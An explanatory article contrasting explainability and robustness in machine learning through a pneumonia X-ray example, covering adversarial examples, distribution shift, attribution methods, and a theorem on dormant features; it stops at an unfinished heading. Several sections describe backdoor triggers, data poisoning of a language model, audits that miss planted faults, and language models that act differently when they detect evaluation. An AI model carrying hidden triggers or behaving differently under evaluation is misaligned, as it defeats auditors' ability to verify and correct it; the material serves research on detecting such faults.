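# Explainability and Robustness in AI: How the Two Questions Differ and Where They Overlap

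## What does each question ask about a model?

Explainability and robustness are properties that engineers, regulators and users look for in machine-learning models. Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true account of why a model produced an output or behaves as it does. Robustness is the degree to which the model's behaviour or performance holds up across a stated set of changes to its inputs or data. Modern methods don't automatically produce either property. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs fit a set of examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. A network can therefore give good answers for unknown reasons and stop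 doing so under untested conditions.

### The model as a function

A trained model, however large, is a function. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is an input, $\theta$ are the parameters fixed by training, and the function's value is the prediction. Since the parameters are fixed, we can drop the subscript and write $f(x)$.

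A classifier might check chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Its input $x$ is a grid of pixel brightnesses, and its output $f(x)$ is a score between 0 and 1. The hospital's software reports pneumonia when the score passes a threshold. The developers collected X-rays from a few hospitals, each with a label $y$ from a radiologist, then trained the model on some and held out the rest. The model's held-out accuracy is the share of the held-out images it classifies correctly.

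Held-out accuracy measures how well the model performs on new images that resemble the old ones. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Trustworthy AI* that the classical theory of generalization has the same restriction, since the unseen data typically share the distribution of the training data. In deployment, the model may have to handle scanners, patients and working practices that its training images never included. Robustness is how well it still performs under those conditions. Gambhir and colleagues class explainability, which is not a measure of performance, among "meta questions" about how well people can understand a model and relate it to what they already know.

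### Robustness: which changes, and how much loss?

Start with one X-ray $x$ and its correct label $y$. Let $L(f(x), y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. Now let someone add a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, on condition that its size stays within a budget $\varepsilon$. The worst-case loss around that X-ray is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y).$$

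This quantity is the model's loss under the most damaging of the permitted alterations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, average it over the data and train networks to keep it low. An altered image that stays within the budget and causes the model to make an error is an adversarial example, and resistance to such images is adversarial robustness.

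The budget means little without a way to measure the change. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, list the usual measures: the number of pixels that change ($L_0$), the straight-line distance between the two images ($L_2$), and the largest change to any single pixel ($L_\infty$). An $L_\infty$ limit of two brightness levels lets an attacker change every pixel of the X-ray by an amount too small to see. An $L_0$ limit of fifty pixels lets the attacker paint a small white dot, which could fool a model that withstands the invisible change.

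Nobody can try every $\delta$, so attack programs search for one that changes the model's answer. They compute which direction of change in the pixels raises the loss, take a step that way, pull the image back inside the budget and repeat. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish testing from mathematical verification. An attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the answer, and a proof gives a lower bound.

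Most hospitals will never meet an attacker with a pixel budget, but all of them eventually buy a new scanner. In that case the whole population of images changes, which is a distribution shift, and the standard formula looks at averages:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(f(x), y)].$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is a family of data distributions that the model might face. The formula gives the worst expected (average) loss over this family ("sup" is the maximum, or the value that the averages approach if none attains it). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls the family an ambiguity set. A common choice includes every distribution within some distance of the observed data. If that distance is zero, only the observed data remain, and the formula reduces to ordinary average loss.

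A more concrete family suits the hospitals better. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) divide the data into groups and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every possible mixture of them. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, so the formula reduces to the highest average loss in any one group. If each hospital is a group, the model's score is its score at its worst hospital, which can differ greatly from its overall average. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which waterbirds mostly appeared over water. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They also warn against making the family too broad, because training for implausible distributions makes a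 model too pessimistic about the plausible ones.

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution that results from moving each image by up to $\varepsilon$ while keeping its label, the second formula equals the first averaged over the data.

Blur, noise and bad exposure are a third case. They alter single images, as an attack does, but nobody picks them to do harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore measure an average over corruptions $c$ in place of a maximum:

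$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,].$$

One robustness benchmark for photographs applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. For a model that reads X-rays, the corruptions might include blur from a patient breathing during the exposure. Average performance across such corruptions is easier to estimate than worst-case performance, but it provides a weaker guarantee.

The statement "the classifier is robust" is too vague to check. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the intuitive idea that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output, but finds it too abstract to use because it doesn't specify which changes count as small or which outputs matter. The paper asks for two specifications, robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*, plus a limit on how much deviation is tolerated, which gets stricter as the stakes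 rise. A checkable claim would be that, on images from six named hospitals, the model still catches at least 90% of pneumonia cases under any change of up to two brightness levels per pixel. A claim about the share of the model's alarms that are correct would be a different one, and the same model might fail it.

The tolerated loss can be measured as the level of error after the change or as the increase in error from the level before it. Hendrycks and Dietterich report both for a series of image classifiers. On corrupted pictures, ResNet-50 made on average about 77% as many errors as the older AlexNet. But most of that improvement came from ResNet-50 being a better classifier on uncorrupted pictures, and corruption increased the error of both networks by nearly the same amount.

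#### A stable answer can be a wrong one

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define perturbation robustness, which does not depend on the label. It is the probability that the model gives the same answer before and after a minor change, $f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)$, where $\varepsilon$ now stands for a randomly drawn perturbation and not a budget. This measures how stable the model's answers are, whereas corruption robustness measures whether they are correct, $f(c(x)) = y$.

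These measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose the pneumonia model is a constant function that answers "healthy" to every image. Its answer never changes, so its stability is perfect, and corruption such as blur doesn't lower its accuracy. In a screening clinic where 90% of patients are healthy, that accuracy is 90%. But its worst-case loss is high on every sick patient, because that formula includes $y$, and its accuracy falls to 40% when the data shifts to a ward where 40% of patients are healthy.

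A model that does look at the image can also be too stable. The first formula holds $y$ fixed while the picture changes, which makes sense only if the changes don't alter the right answer. If the permitted changes were large enough, an attacker could erase the shadow of the pneumonia, and a model that still reported pneumonia would be stable but wrong. Mądry and colleagues therefore choose the permitted set to capture perceptual similarity between images.

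### Explainability: an account of what, and for whom?

A local explanation, $E(f, x)$, accounts for one output, such as why a classifier gave a patient's X-ray a score of 0.91. A global explanation, $E(f)$, accounts for the model as a whole, such as what the classifier responds to in general.

Feature attribution is the most familiar local method. It scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. For an image, these scores form a saliency map, which might highlight the lower right lung on a chest X-ray. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such a map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not what it does with them. In her example, the saliency maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for a photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

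A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused the loan at an income of £30,000 but would have agreed at £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would produce the other result, though they note that describing several different changes may be more helpful, particularly when the person cannot alter the variable in question. This doesn't require looking inside the model. For the X-ray, the counterfactual might be the same image without one hazy area, which the model would score at 0.2.

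Both methods are post hoc, meaning that people apply them to an existing model. Rudin would rather developers build inherently interpretable models, simple enough that their own rules or weights are the explanation. She points to a list of three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in American courts that uses more than 130 factors. Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy.

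Mechanistic interpretability tries to understand the inner workings of networks that nobody designed to be readable. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. The results can be strange, as with one small network that had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect. The aim is usually a global explanation of how the model solves a whole class of problems.

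#### Faithful to the model, and of use to someone

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them off wrong answers, even though every explanation would misrepresent the model's reasoning.

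An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model computes them. Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in her data. A second model that used race could reproduce most of these predictions. The explanation "because they are black" would then accurately predict the first model's output but misdescribe its computation, which doesn't use race. She adds that no post hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the model and make the original unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations lose information, and conclude that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks and regions of input. They would apply the same tests to simple models, because the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs to be checked.

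Faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation usable. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define an explainable system as one that gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear to a given audience. A radiologist can compare a saliency map with the lung underneath it. The patient probably can't, and cannot act on a counterfactual the way a loan applicant can. An engineer looking for a fault may need a list of the model's internal parts, which would confuse both the patient and the applicant.

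#### Interpretability and explainability

Many authors distinguish interpretability from explainability, but they disagree about how. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature, which are that interpretable models are explainable by default, that explainable models are interpretable by default, and that the words are interchangeable. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took explainability to concern a model's outputs and interpretability its inner workings. Gambhir and colleagues instead use interpretability for a model's structure and explainability for the link from that structure to knowledge of the field. By their definitions, an engineer who finds a unit in the X-ray network that responds to a certain pale curve has interpreted something, but there is an explanation only once a doctor recognises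 the curve as the edge of a pool of fluid. Below, "explainability" covers all these meanings, except where a source separates the terms.

### A reason and a guarantee

Suppose the classifier reports pneumonia for one patient, and the radiologist asks why. The answer describes what the network computed, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the patient has pneumonia. An explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist that one should be able to interpret incorrect predictions just like correct ones.

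The hospital's safety officer instead wants a guarantee about images that nobody has taken yet. Both worst-case formulas contain the correct label and range over many cases, either every perturbation up to $\varepsilon$ or every hospital in the family, so a single bad perturbation or hospital is enough to break the guarantee. The guarantee would be just as useful without the model's reasons, and even a clear reason does not supply it. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, writes that interpretability "yields clarity, not a guarantee", and that a model people can read is not necessarily robust.

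In principle, a good enough global explanation would also answer the robustness question. If $E(f)$ predicted every output, the safety officer could use it to work out the worst case. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Their 2025 review judged that the field was still a long way from most of its goals.

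## Can a model pass one test and fail the other?

A model can be fully explainable and fragile, or robust and opaque. A made-up example with two features is enough to show both.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier can use two features of a chest X-ray. One is a hazy patch in the lung, a real sign of the disease, which agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time at every hospital. The other is a small marker in the corner of the image. Staff at the hospital that supplied the training data add the marker for every patient with pneumonia and nobody else, so it agrees with the diagnosis 100% of the time there. Other hospitals use the marker for unrelated reasons, and there it agrees only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance because half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia.

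### Four combinations

The rule "report pneumonia if the marker is present" needs no separate explanation, and a patient could understand it. But its accuracy is 100% at the training hospital and 50% everywhere else.

Suppose a deep network reads the raw pixels, and its answers always match a different rule, "report pneumonia if there is a hazy patch". Engineers have its millions of weights but can't work out that it detects a hazy patch, let alone how. It is 90% accurate at every hospital. If the hospitals require at least 85% accuracy at the worst site, the network qualifies and the marker rule doesn't.

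A model can also pass both tests or fail both. A model that is just the hazy-patch rule written down in one line is both explainable and robust, while a network that has learned to detect the marker is neither.

| Model | Explainable? | Accuracy at the training hospital | Accuracy elsewhere | Robust to a change of hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line rule on the marker | Yes | 100% | 50% | No |
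| One-line rule on the hazy patch | Yes | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Opaque network that detects the marker | No | 100% | 50% | No |
| Opaque network that detects the hazy patch | No | 90% | 90% | Yes |

The fragile models are more accurate on held-out images from the training hospital, so a developer who selects by held-out accuracy will choose one of them. The last column covers only one kind of change. The marker rule could keep its 100% accuracy if faint pixel noise were added to the training hospital's images, because the marker would still be legible.

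A model can pass one test and fail the other because robustness depends only on which output the model gives for each input, whereas explainability also depends on how the model produces that output. The hazy-patch rule and the hazy-patch network give the same answer to every image, so they are equally robust by definition. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table with a shared rule for clock arithmetic, where each model assigns a probability to every possible answer and the two make identical predictions. A five-hour clock has 25 sums. By Lžičař's formulas, editing the lookup table can change its predictions in 100 independent ways, because each sum can be edited separately, while editing the shared rule can change them in only 4. An explanation of how the lookup table works would be false of the shared rule, and nobody could discover this by comparing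 their answers.

A perfect explanation of the marker rule also leaves out what other hospitals do with the marker. Anyone can use the rule to predict the output for any image, but the fall to 50% depends on those hospitals' practices. The safety officer needs to know both the rule and the practices to work out the worst case.

### The separation theorem

Images from a second hospital would expose the marker rule at once. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, consider a tester who has no such images, only inputs from one source, their correct labels, and the model's outputs on them. They call anything computable from the joint distribution of these three a prediction-side certificate. Examples include accuracy, calibration (whether cases with a score of 0.8 turn out positive about 80% of the time), and conformal coverage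 (how often the set contains the right answer when a model gives a set of possible answers).

Their separation theorem states that two models can agree exactly on every such certificate but differ in mechanism and in accuracy after deployment. The difference in mechanism can be arbitrarily large, and the accuracy gap can be anything below 50 percentage points.

The proof uses a feature that is dormant, meaning that it never varies in the test data. Let $x_1$ be the hazy patch, coded as $+1$ if present and $-1$ if absent. Let $v$ be 1 if the image has a border that a certain brand of scanner adds, and 0 otherwise. A reliable model and a compromised one compute the scores

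$$s(x) = x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s'(x) = x_1 - 3v,$$

and each reports pneumonia when its score is above zero. Nobody at the test hospital owns that brand of scanner, so $v = 0$ in every test image and the scores are equal on each one. Both models get 90% right, with the same calibration and the same coverage. They would tie on any other measure of those outputs too, including measures that nobody has thought of yet, and a larger test set from the same hospital would change nothing.

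After deployment, 40% of images come from the other scanner, whatever the diagnosis. On those images the compromised model's score is $-2$ or $-4$, so it always answers "healthy", which is right for half the patients. Its accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74,$$

while the reliable model stays at 90%. The overall figure understates the harm. The reliable model catches 90% of pneumonia cases and the compromised one catches 54%, because it misses every sick patient whose image has the border.

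To compare mechanisms, Shakhovska and colleagues look at how strongly the score responds to each feature. In this example, ignoring signs, the response is $(1, 0)$ for the reliable model and $(1, 3)$ for the compromised one. They measure the similarity of these two profiles by the cosine of the angle between them, which is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. Identical profiles would score 1, and a large enough weight on $v$ would bring the similarity arbitrarily close to zero.

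They call this similarity "fidelity", but it is different from faithfulness. The profile $(1, 3)$ describes the compromised model accurately, yet it scores badly because it differs from the profile of a model that the auditor already trusts. Without a trusted model for comparison, an auditor would see a weight of $-3$ on the scanner border and have to judge whether a border should matter.

A test that uses only sampled predictions therefore gets the same evidence from both models, so it flags each equally often, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models that behave differently when they can detect that they are being evaluated. The results of a finite set of behavioural tests may then fit several hypotheses about how the model behaves when it is not being evaluated.

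#### Hidden triggers and rare conditions

The dormant feature is an idealisation, but people can build one on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, which corresponds to $v$. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. This test would miss a mechanism that approves any application with a certain slight alteration, because ordinary applications almost never contain it.

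Dormant features also arise without malice. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test on data with very little snow and a customer then drives only in a snowy region.

Snow is rare in that test data but not absent, so the exact theorem doesn't apply. Shakhovska and colleagues have a second theorem for nearly dormant features. If the variance of $v$ in the test data is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the difference between the two models' certificates shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, while the difference in mechanism remains. In their simulation, coverage differed by less than half a percentage point for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1, and the gap in fidelity stayed near 0.4.

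In the X-ray example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ corresponds to a border on about 1% of test images. The compromised model's test accuracy would then be 89.6%. On 1,000 images that means about four extra errors, while chance alone typically shifts the count by nine or ten. But a tester who checked the ten or so images with borders separately would find that the model labels all of them "healthy". A nearly dormant feature has too little effect on average accuracy to be noticed, but a breakdown by group can reveal it if the tester chooses the right group.

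### What the experiments found

Shakhovska and colleagues first tested the construction on synthetic data. They added a column of zeros to an ordinary classification problem and gave it a weight of 8 in the compromised model. Both models scored 82.4% for accuracy and 88.2% for coverage, but fidelity was 1.00 for one and 0.19 for the other. When the column became active, the compromised model's accuracy dropped to 40.9%. This confirms the algebra, although almost no other result was possible.

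A poisoning experiment on real text is more informative. The researchers collected 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war, and trained a simple linear classifier to predict from the text which messages people would forward heavily. They simulated an attacker who inserts a rare cue into some of the heavily forwarded training messages and, after deployment, adds the same cue to other messages. Attack success is the share of little-forwarded messages that the classifier marks as heavily forwarded once they carry the cue. Explanation drift is 1 minus fidelity, so a higher number means the model's weights have moved further from the trusted reference.

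| Share of heavily forwarded training messages with the cue | Validation accuracy | Coverage | Explanation drift | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 90% | 0.098 | 28% |
| 15% | 75% | 89% | 0.105 | 66% |
| 35% | 79% | 90% | 0.120 | 77% |
| 60% | 82% | 89% | 0.150 | 84% |
| 80% | 89% | 90% | 0.177 | 88% |

Accuracy rose during the attack because the validation messages also contained the cue, which made them easier to classify. In a separate run, the researchers validated on messages without the cue. Attack success rose from 24% to 89%, while coverage stayed within one percentage point of 90%, as the theorem predicts.

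The explanation measure, drift, did respond to the poisoning, and Shakhovska and colleagues stress that it correlated with attack success at 0.79. But they set the limit for acceptable drift at 0.20, and the poisoned model never reached it, so an auditor applying their certificate would have approved the model at every level of poisoning. Most of the damage came early. With 15% of the messages poisoned, attack success had more than doubled while drift had risen by 0.007. In another of their experiments, a model with no poisoning had a drift of 0.18 because it had only 2,400 training messages. The list of features behind the score was more useful than the score. Parts of the cue made up half of the twenty features whose influence grew most, so someone reading that list would probably have noticed the cue.

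They also offer evidence that the two kinds of certificate fail under different conditions. For a classifier trained on January's messages, coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% in May as the news changed, while explanation drift stayed the same. However, drift compares the January model's weights with a fixed reference, so the later messages could not have affected it. When they cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, drift rose from 0.13 to 0.33 while January coverage stayed above 90%. The smaller training set still made the predictions worse, with January accuracy falling from 87% to 72%. Coverage can stay high when accuracy falls because a less certain model gives larger sets of answers.

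### Testers who choose their inputs

The theorem assumes that the tester uses only inputs drawn from the test distribution. A tester who can edit images isn't limited to those inputs. If the tester pastes the scanner border onto every test image, so that $v = 1$ throughout, the compromised model always answers "healthy" and scores 50%, while the reliable model still scores 90%. The tester doesn't need access to the weights to do this.

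Shakhovska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, "under the theorem's information constraints", nobody can certify a model against this kind of fault before deployment if the company keeps its internals closed. That qualification is important because black-box access normally lets an auditor choose the inputs and see the outputs, though not look inside the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists the ability to query a system repeatedly among the advantages of this kind of audit.

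The same problem affects their treatment of certified robustness, a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. They class it as a prediction-side guarantee because it concerns the relation between inputs and outputs. But the theorem covers only outputs on inputs that the test distribution can produce, while a certificate covers every input within the budget, including images with a faint border that no test image has.

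For a linear model the calculation is short. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different answer as

$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_2},$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant, zero here. For a test image with a hazy patch, the distance is 1 for the reliable model and $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, for the compromised one. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 and raising $v$ by 0.3 is enough to bring the compromised model's score to zero. So a robustness certificate does separate the pair, and with the same number, 0.32, that measured the difference in their mechanisms.

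The robustness test separates the two models only if the budget is big enough and lets $v$ change. Both models would pass at a budget of 0.3, but only the reliable one would pass at 0.5. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes the same limit for hidden triggers. A certified model resists triggers that fit within the certified budget, but the certificate does not cover physical objects in the scene or triggers that depend on the input's meaning.

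#### Finding the right input

Setting $v$ to 1 is easy for someone who already suspects the scanner border, but an X-ray has many other features that the test data might never vary. Srivastava calculates that if a trigger occurs in 0.1% of test inputs, random sampling takes 1,000 inputs on average to hit it once, and 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The tester must also notice that the output is wrong.

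Choosing inputs cleverly doesn't always help. Srivastava constructs models whose trigger inputs are scattered so irregularly that a tester can't use earlier answers to decide where to look next. If trigger inputs make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, a tester with $m$ queries has at most an $m\varepsilon$ chance of finding one, so 100 queries at 0.1% give at most a 10% chance. These are worst cases, and a scanner border or a patch of snow is much easier to guess. Srivastava cautions that the constructions don't show that typical trained models behave this way.

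*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a language model with a hidden behaviour triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without any prompt, to see whether traces of the trigger would appear. Only one text was related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the behaviour.

### Explanations can miss the fault too

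Whether an explanation reveals the weight on $v$ depends on the method. One of the most popular, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in output when it joins. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the result for a linear model, when the method breaks any correlations between the features, as

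$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ its value in the case at hand, and $\mu_i$ its average in some reference data. Suppose the auditor explains test images and uses other test images as the reference. Then $v$ and its average are both zero, and its credit is $-3 \times (0 - 0) = 0$. The hazy patch gets all the credit in both models, so the explanations are as identical as the predictions.

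Shakhovska and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on the Telegram task and planted a trigger phrase. At a poisoning rate of 20%, attack success was 99%, while coverage on clean messages stayed between 88% and 90%. Feature attributions computed on clean messages didn't reveal the trigger either. They call this a boundary case and say the theorem doesn't guarantee that every explanation will expose every dormant fault.

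The problem extends beyond one model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on reference data, and which treat features separately when the model does. These methods include Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, another common method. They prove that, for reasonably flexible models, such scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature. In particular, a score of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. They recommend changing the feature many times and recording the model's output, which amounts to a small robustness test.

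Attributions can also err in the other direction, by crediting a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues distinguish the version of the Shapley value used above from one that keeps the correlations in the data. The version that keeps them can credit a feature for predicting another feature. Suppose it is applied at the training hospital to the one-line rule on the hazy patch, with outputs coded as $\pm 1$. On an image with both the patch and the marker, the patch gets a credit of 0.6 and the marker 0.4, although the rule never uses the marker. An auditor could reject the robust model because of the marker's credit. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model that predicted mortality from four measurements, where body mass index received credit even though it wasn't one of the four.

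Gradients, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature, do expose the weight of $-3$. They would fail on a slightly different model, $x_1 - 3v^2$. Since $v$ is always 0 or 1, this model gives the same answers as the compromised one and has the same 74% accuracy after deployment, but its gradient with respect to $v$ is $-6v$, which is zero on every test image. A robustness check would do better, because the nearest input that changes the answer is about 0.55 away from a test image with a hazy patch, compared with 1 for the reliable model.

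The proof by Shakhovska and colleagues avoids this problem by averaging the gradients over reference inputs in which every feature varies. The comparison between the two kinds of certificate is uneven, because the explanation is computed from inputs that the prediction tests did not include. Running the models on those inputs would also show their outputs changing with $v$.

### What access to the weights adds

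Some methods study the weights without relying on any particular input. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for trigger words in small language models that had gone through extra training. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and ranks each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. That ranking alone is nearly useless, because even two unrelated, harmless models trained from the same base produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore scores each token by how far it stands out from its usual value in a handful of harmless models. When the hidden phrase was "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

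Khilar tested the method on 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of model. The top candidate was part of the trigger every time, and Khilar found it without running the suspect models. These models were small, their task was artificial, and the attackers in those 14 cases did not try to hide from the method. The result also does not explain how the backdoor works. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method had examined, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time.

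Other triggers can't be found even with full access to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some kinds of model can contain a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection of the complete weights will detect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a stronger kind of undetectability for one class of deep networks, one that holds however much computing power the inspector has.

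The separation theorem therefore proves that sampled testing can't reveal what a feature does if the test data never vary it, no matter how much data there is or what statistic is computed from it. As Shakhovska and colleagues say, this is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how many real models contain such a feature. The claim in their title, that explanations are indispensable, also requires assuming that the tester can't choose inputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have more than black-box access. The best support for their position here is the practical result that Khilar's method found trigger words no tester would have thought to try.

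Even an auditor who read all the weights would learn only the $-3$ from them. The fall from 90% to 74% also depends on the share of patients whose images have the border, which is 40%, and that number isn't in the model. Srivastava's formula for estimating deployment risk with access to a model's internals also assumes that the auditor has a sample of deployment data.

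## Why are explainability and robustness so often grouped together?

Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers often treat explainability and robustness as a pair, even though a model can have either without the other. Some trace both to the way networks learn. Others group them because engineers need both to make a system safe. One recent paper argues that both are demands for the same kind of stability.

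### A common origin

In deep learning, the pairing goes back at least to 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported two surprising properties of image-recognition networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. One concerned the meaning of the units inside a network, and the other was the existence of adversarial examples. The researchers traced both to the fact that training discovers the network's computation automatically, so the result can be hard to interpret and can behave unexpectedly.

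Each unit in a network produces a number for every image. Researchers used to interpret a unit by collecting the images that gave it the highest numbers and looking for something they shared, such as a round stroke at the top of a handwritten digit. Szegedy and colleagues ran the same search for random combinations of units. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's outputs for an image $x$, $e_i$ picks out unit $i$, and $v$ is a random direction, they compared the images that maximise

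$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle \qquad\text{with those that maximise}\qquad \langle \phi(x), v \rangle.$$

The images for random combinations had as much in common as the images for single units. One combination, for example, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's whole space of outputs rather than in individual units, although they judged by eye how similar the images were.

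They also produced adversarial examples for every image they tried, using changes that were hard to see. They wrote that studying units through ordinary images does not explain how a network behaves on the rest of its possible inputs, which include adversarial examples. The scanner border in the X-ray example went unnoticed for the same reason.

A common origin doesn't mean that opacity causes fragility. Szegedy and colleagues attacked six classifiers of handwritten digits and measured the average change that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Three were linear models, which have no hidden layers, so anyone can print their weights for each digit as a picture. The changes below are root-mean-square differences in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

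| Classifier | Hidden layers | Test error | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 0 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 0 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 0 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with 100 units per hidden layer | 2 | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with 200 units per hidden layer | 2 | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Network with 400 hidden units, built on an autoencoder | 1 | 1.9% | 0.086 |

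The linear model with the weak penalty was about as fragile as the networks with two hidden layers, and more fragile than the network with 400 units. Stronger penalties made the linear models less fragile but also less accurate. Six small classifiers aren't enough for a general conclusion, but in this group simplicity alone didn't make a model more robust.

Later work qualified the finding about units. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes single units that match a visual concept such as "tree", in networks that were never taught the concept. It also interprets adversarial attacks on a classifier as attacks on the units that matter most for a class. Here, knowing what the units do helps describe how an attack succeeds, which links explainability and robustness more closely than a shared cause would.

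### A division of labour in safety research

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means giving a system the right goal, robustness means making it withstand perturbations, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it in operation. They placed interpretability under assurance, as a way for people to inspect the system. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, adopted the same three categories in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series for policymakers with separate papers on robustness and interpretability.

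*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the same year, groups its problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness means withstanding hazards, and monitoring means identifying them, including hidden functions such as backdoors. Explainability has no heading of its own, but explanations are one possible tool for monitoring.

These lists group the properties by purpose. A hospital wants its pneumonia classifier to keep working when the scanner changes, and it wants staff to notice and understand the problem if it doesn't. Robustness reduces failures, and explanations may help people find the causes of those that remain. This reasoning doesn't require that improving one property improves the other, and a safety programme would have little reason to list both if they always came together.

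### The European Commission's researchers

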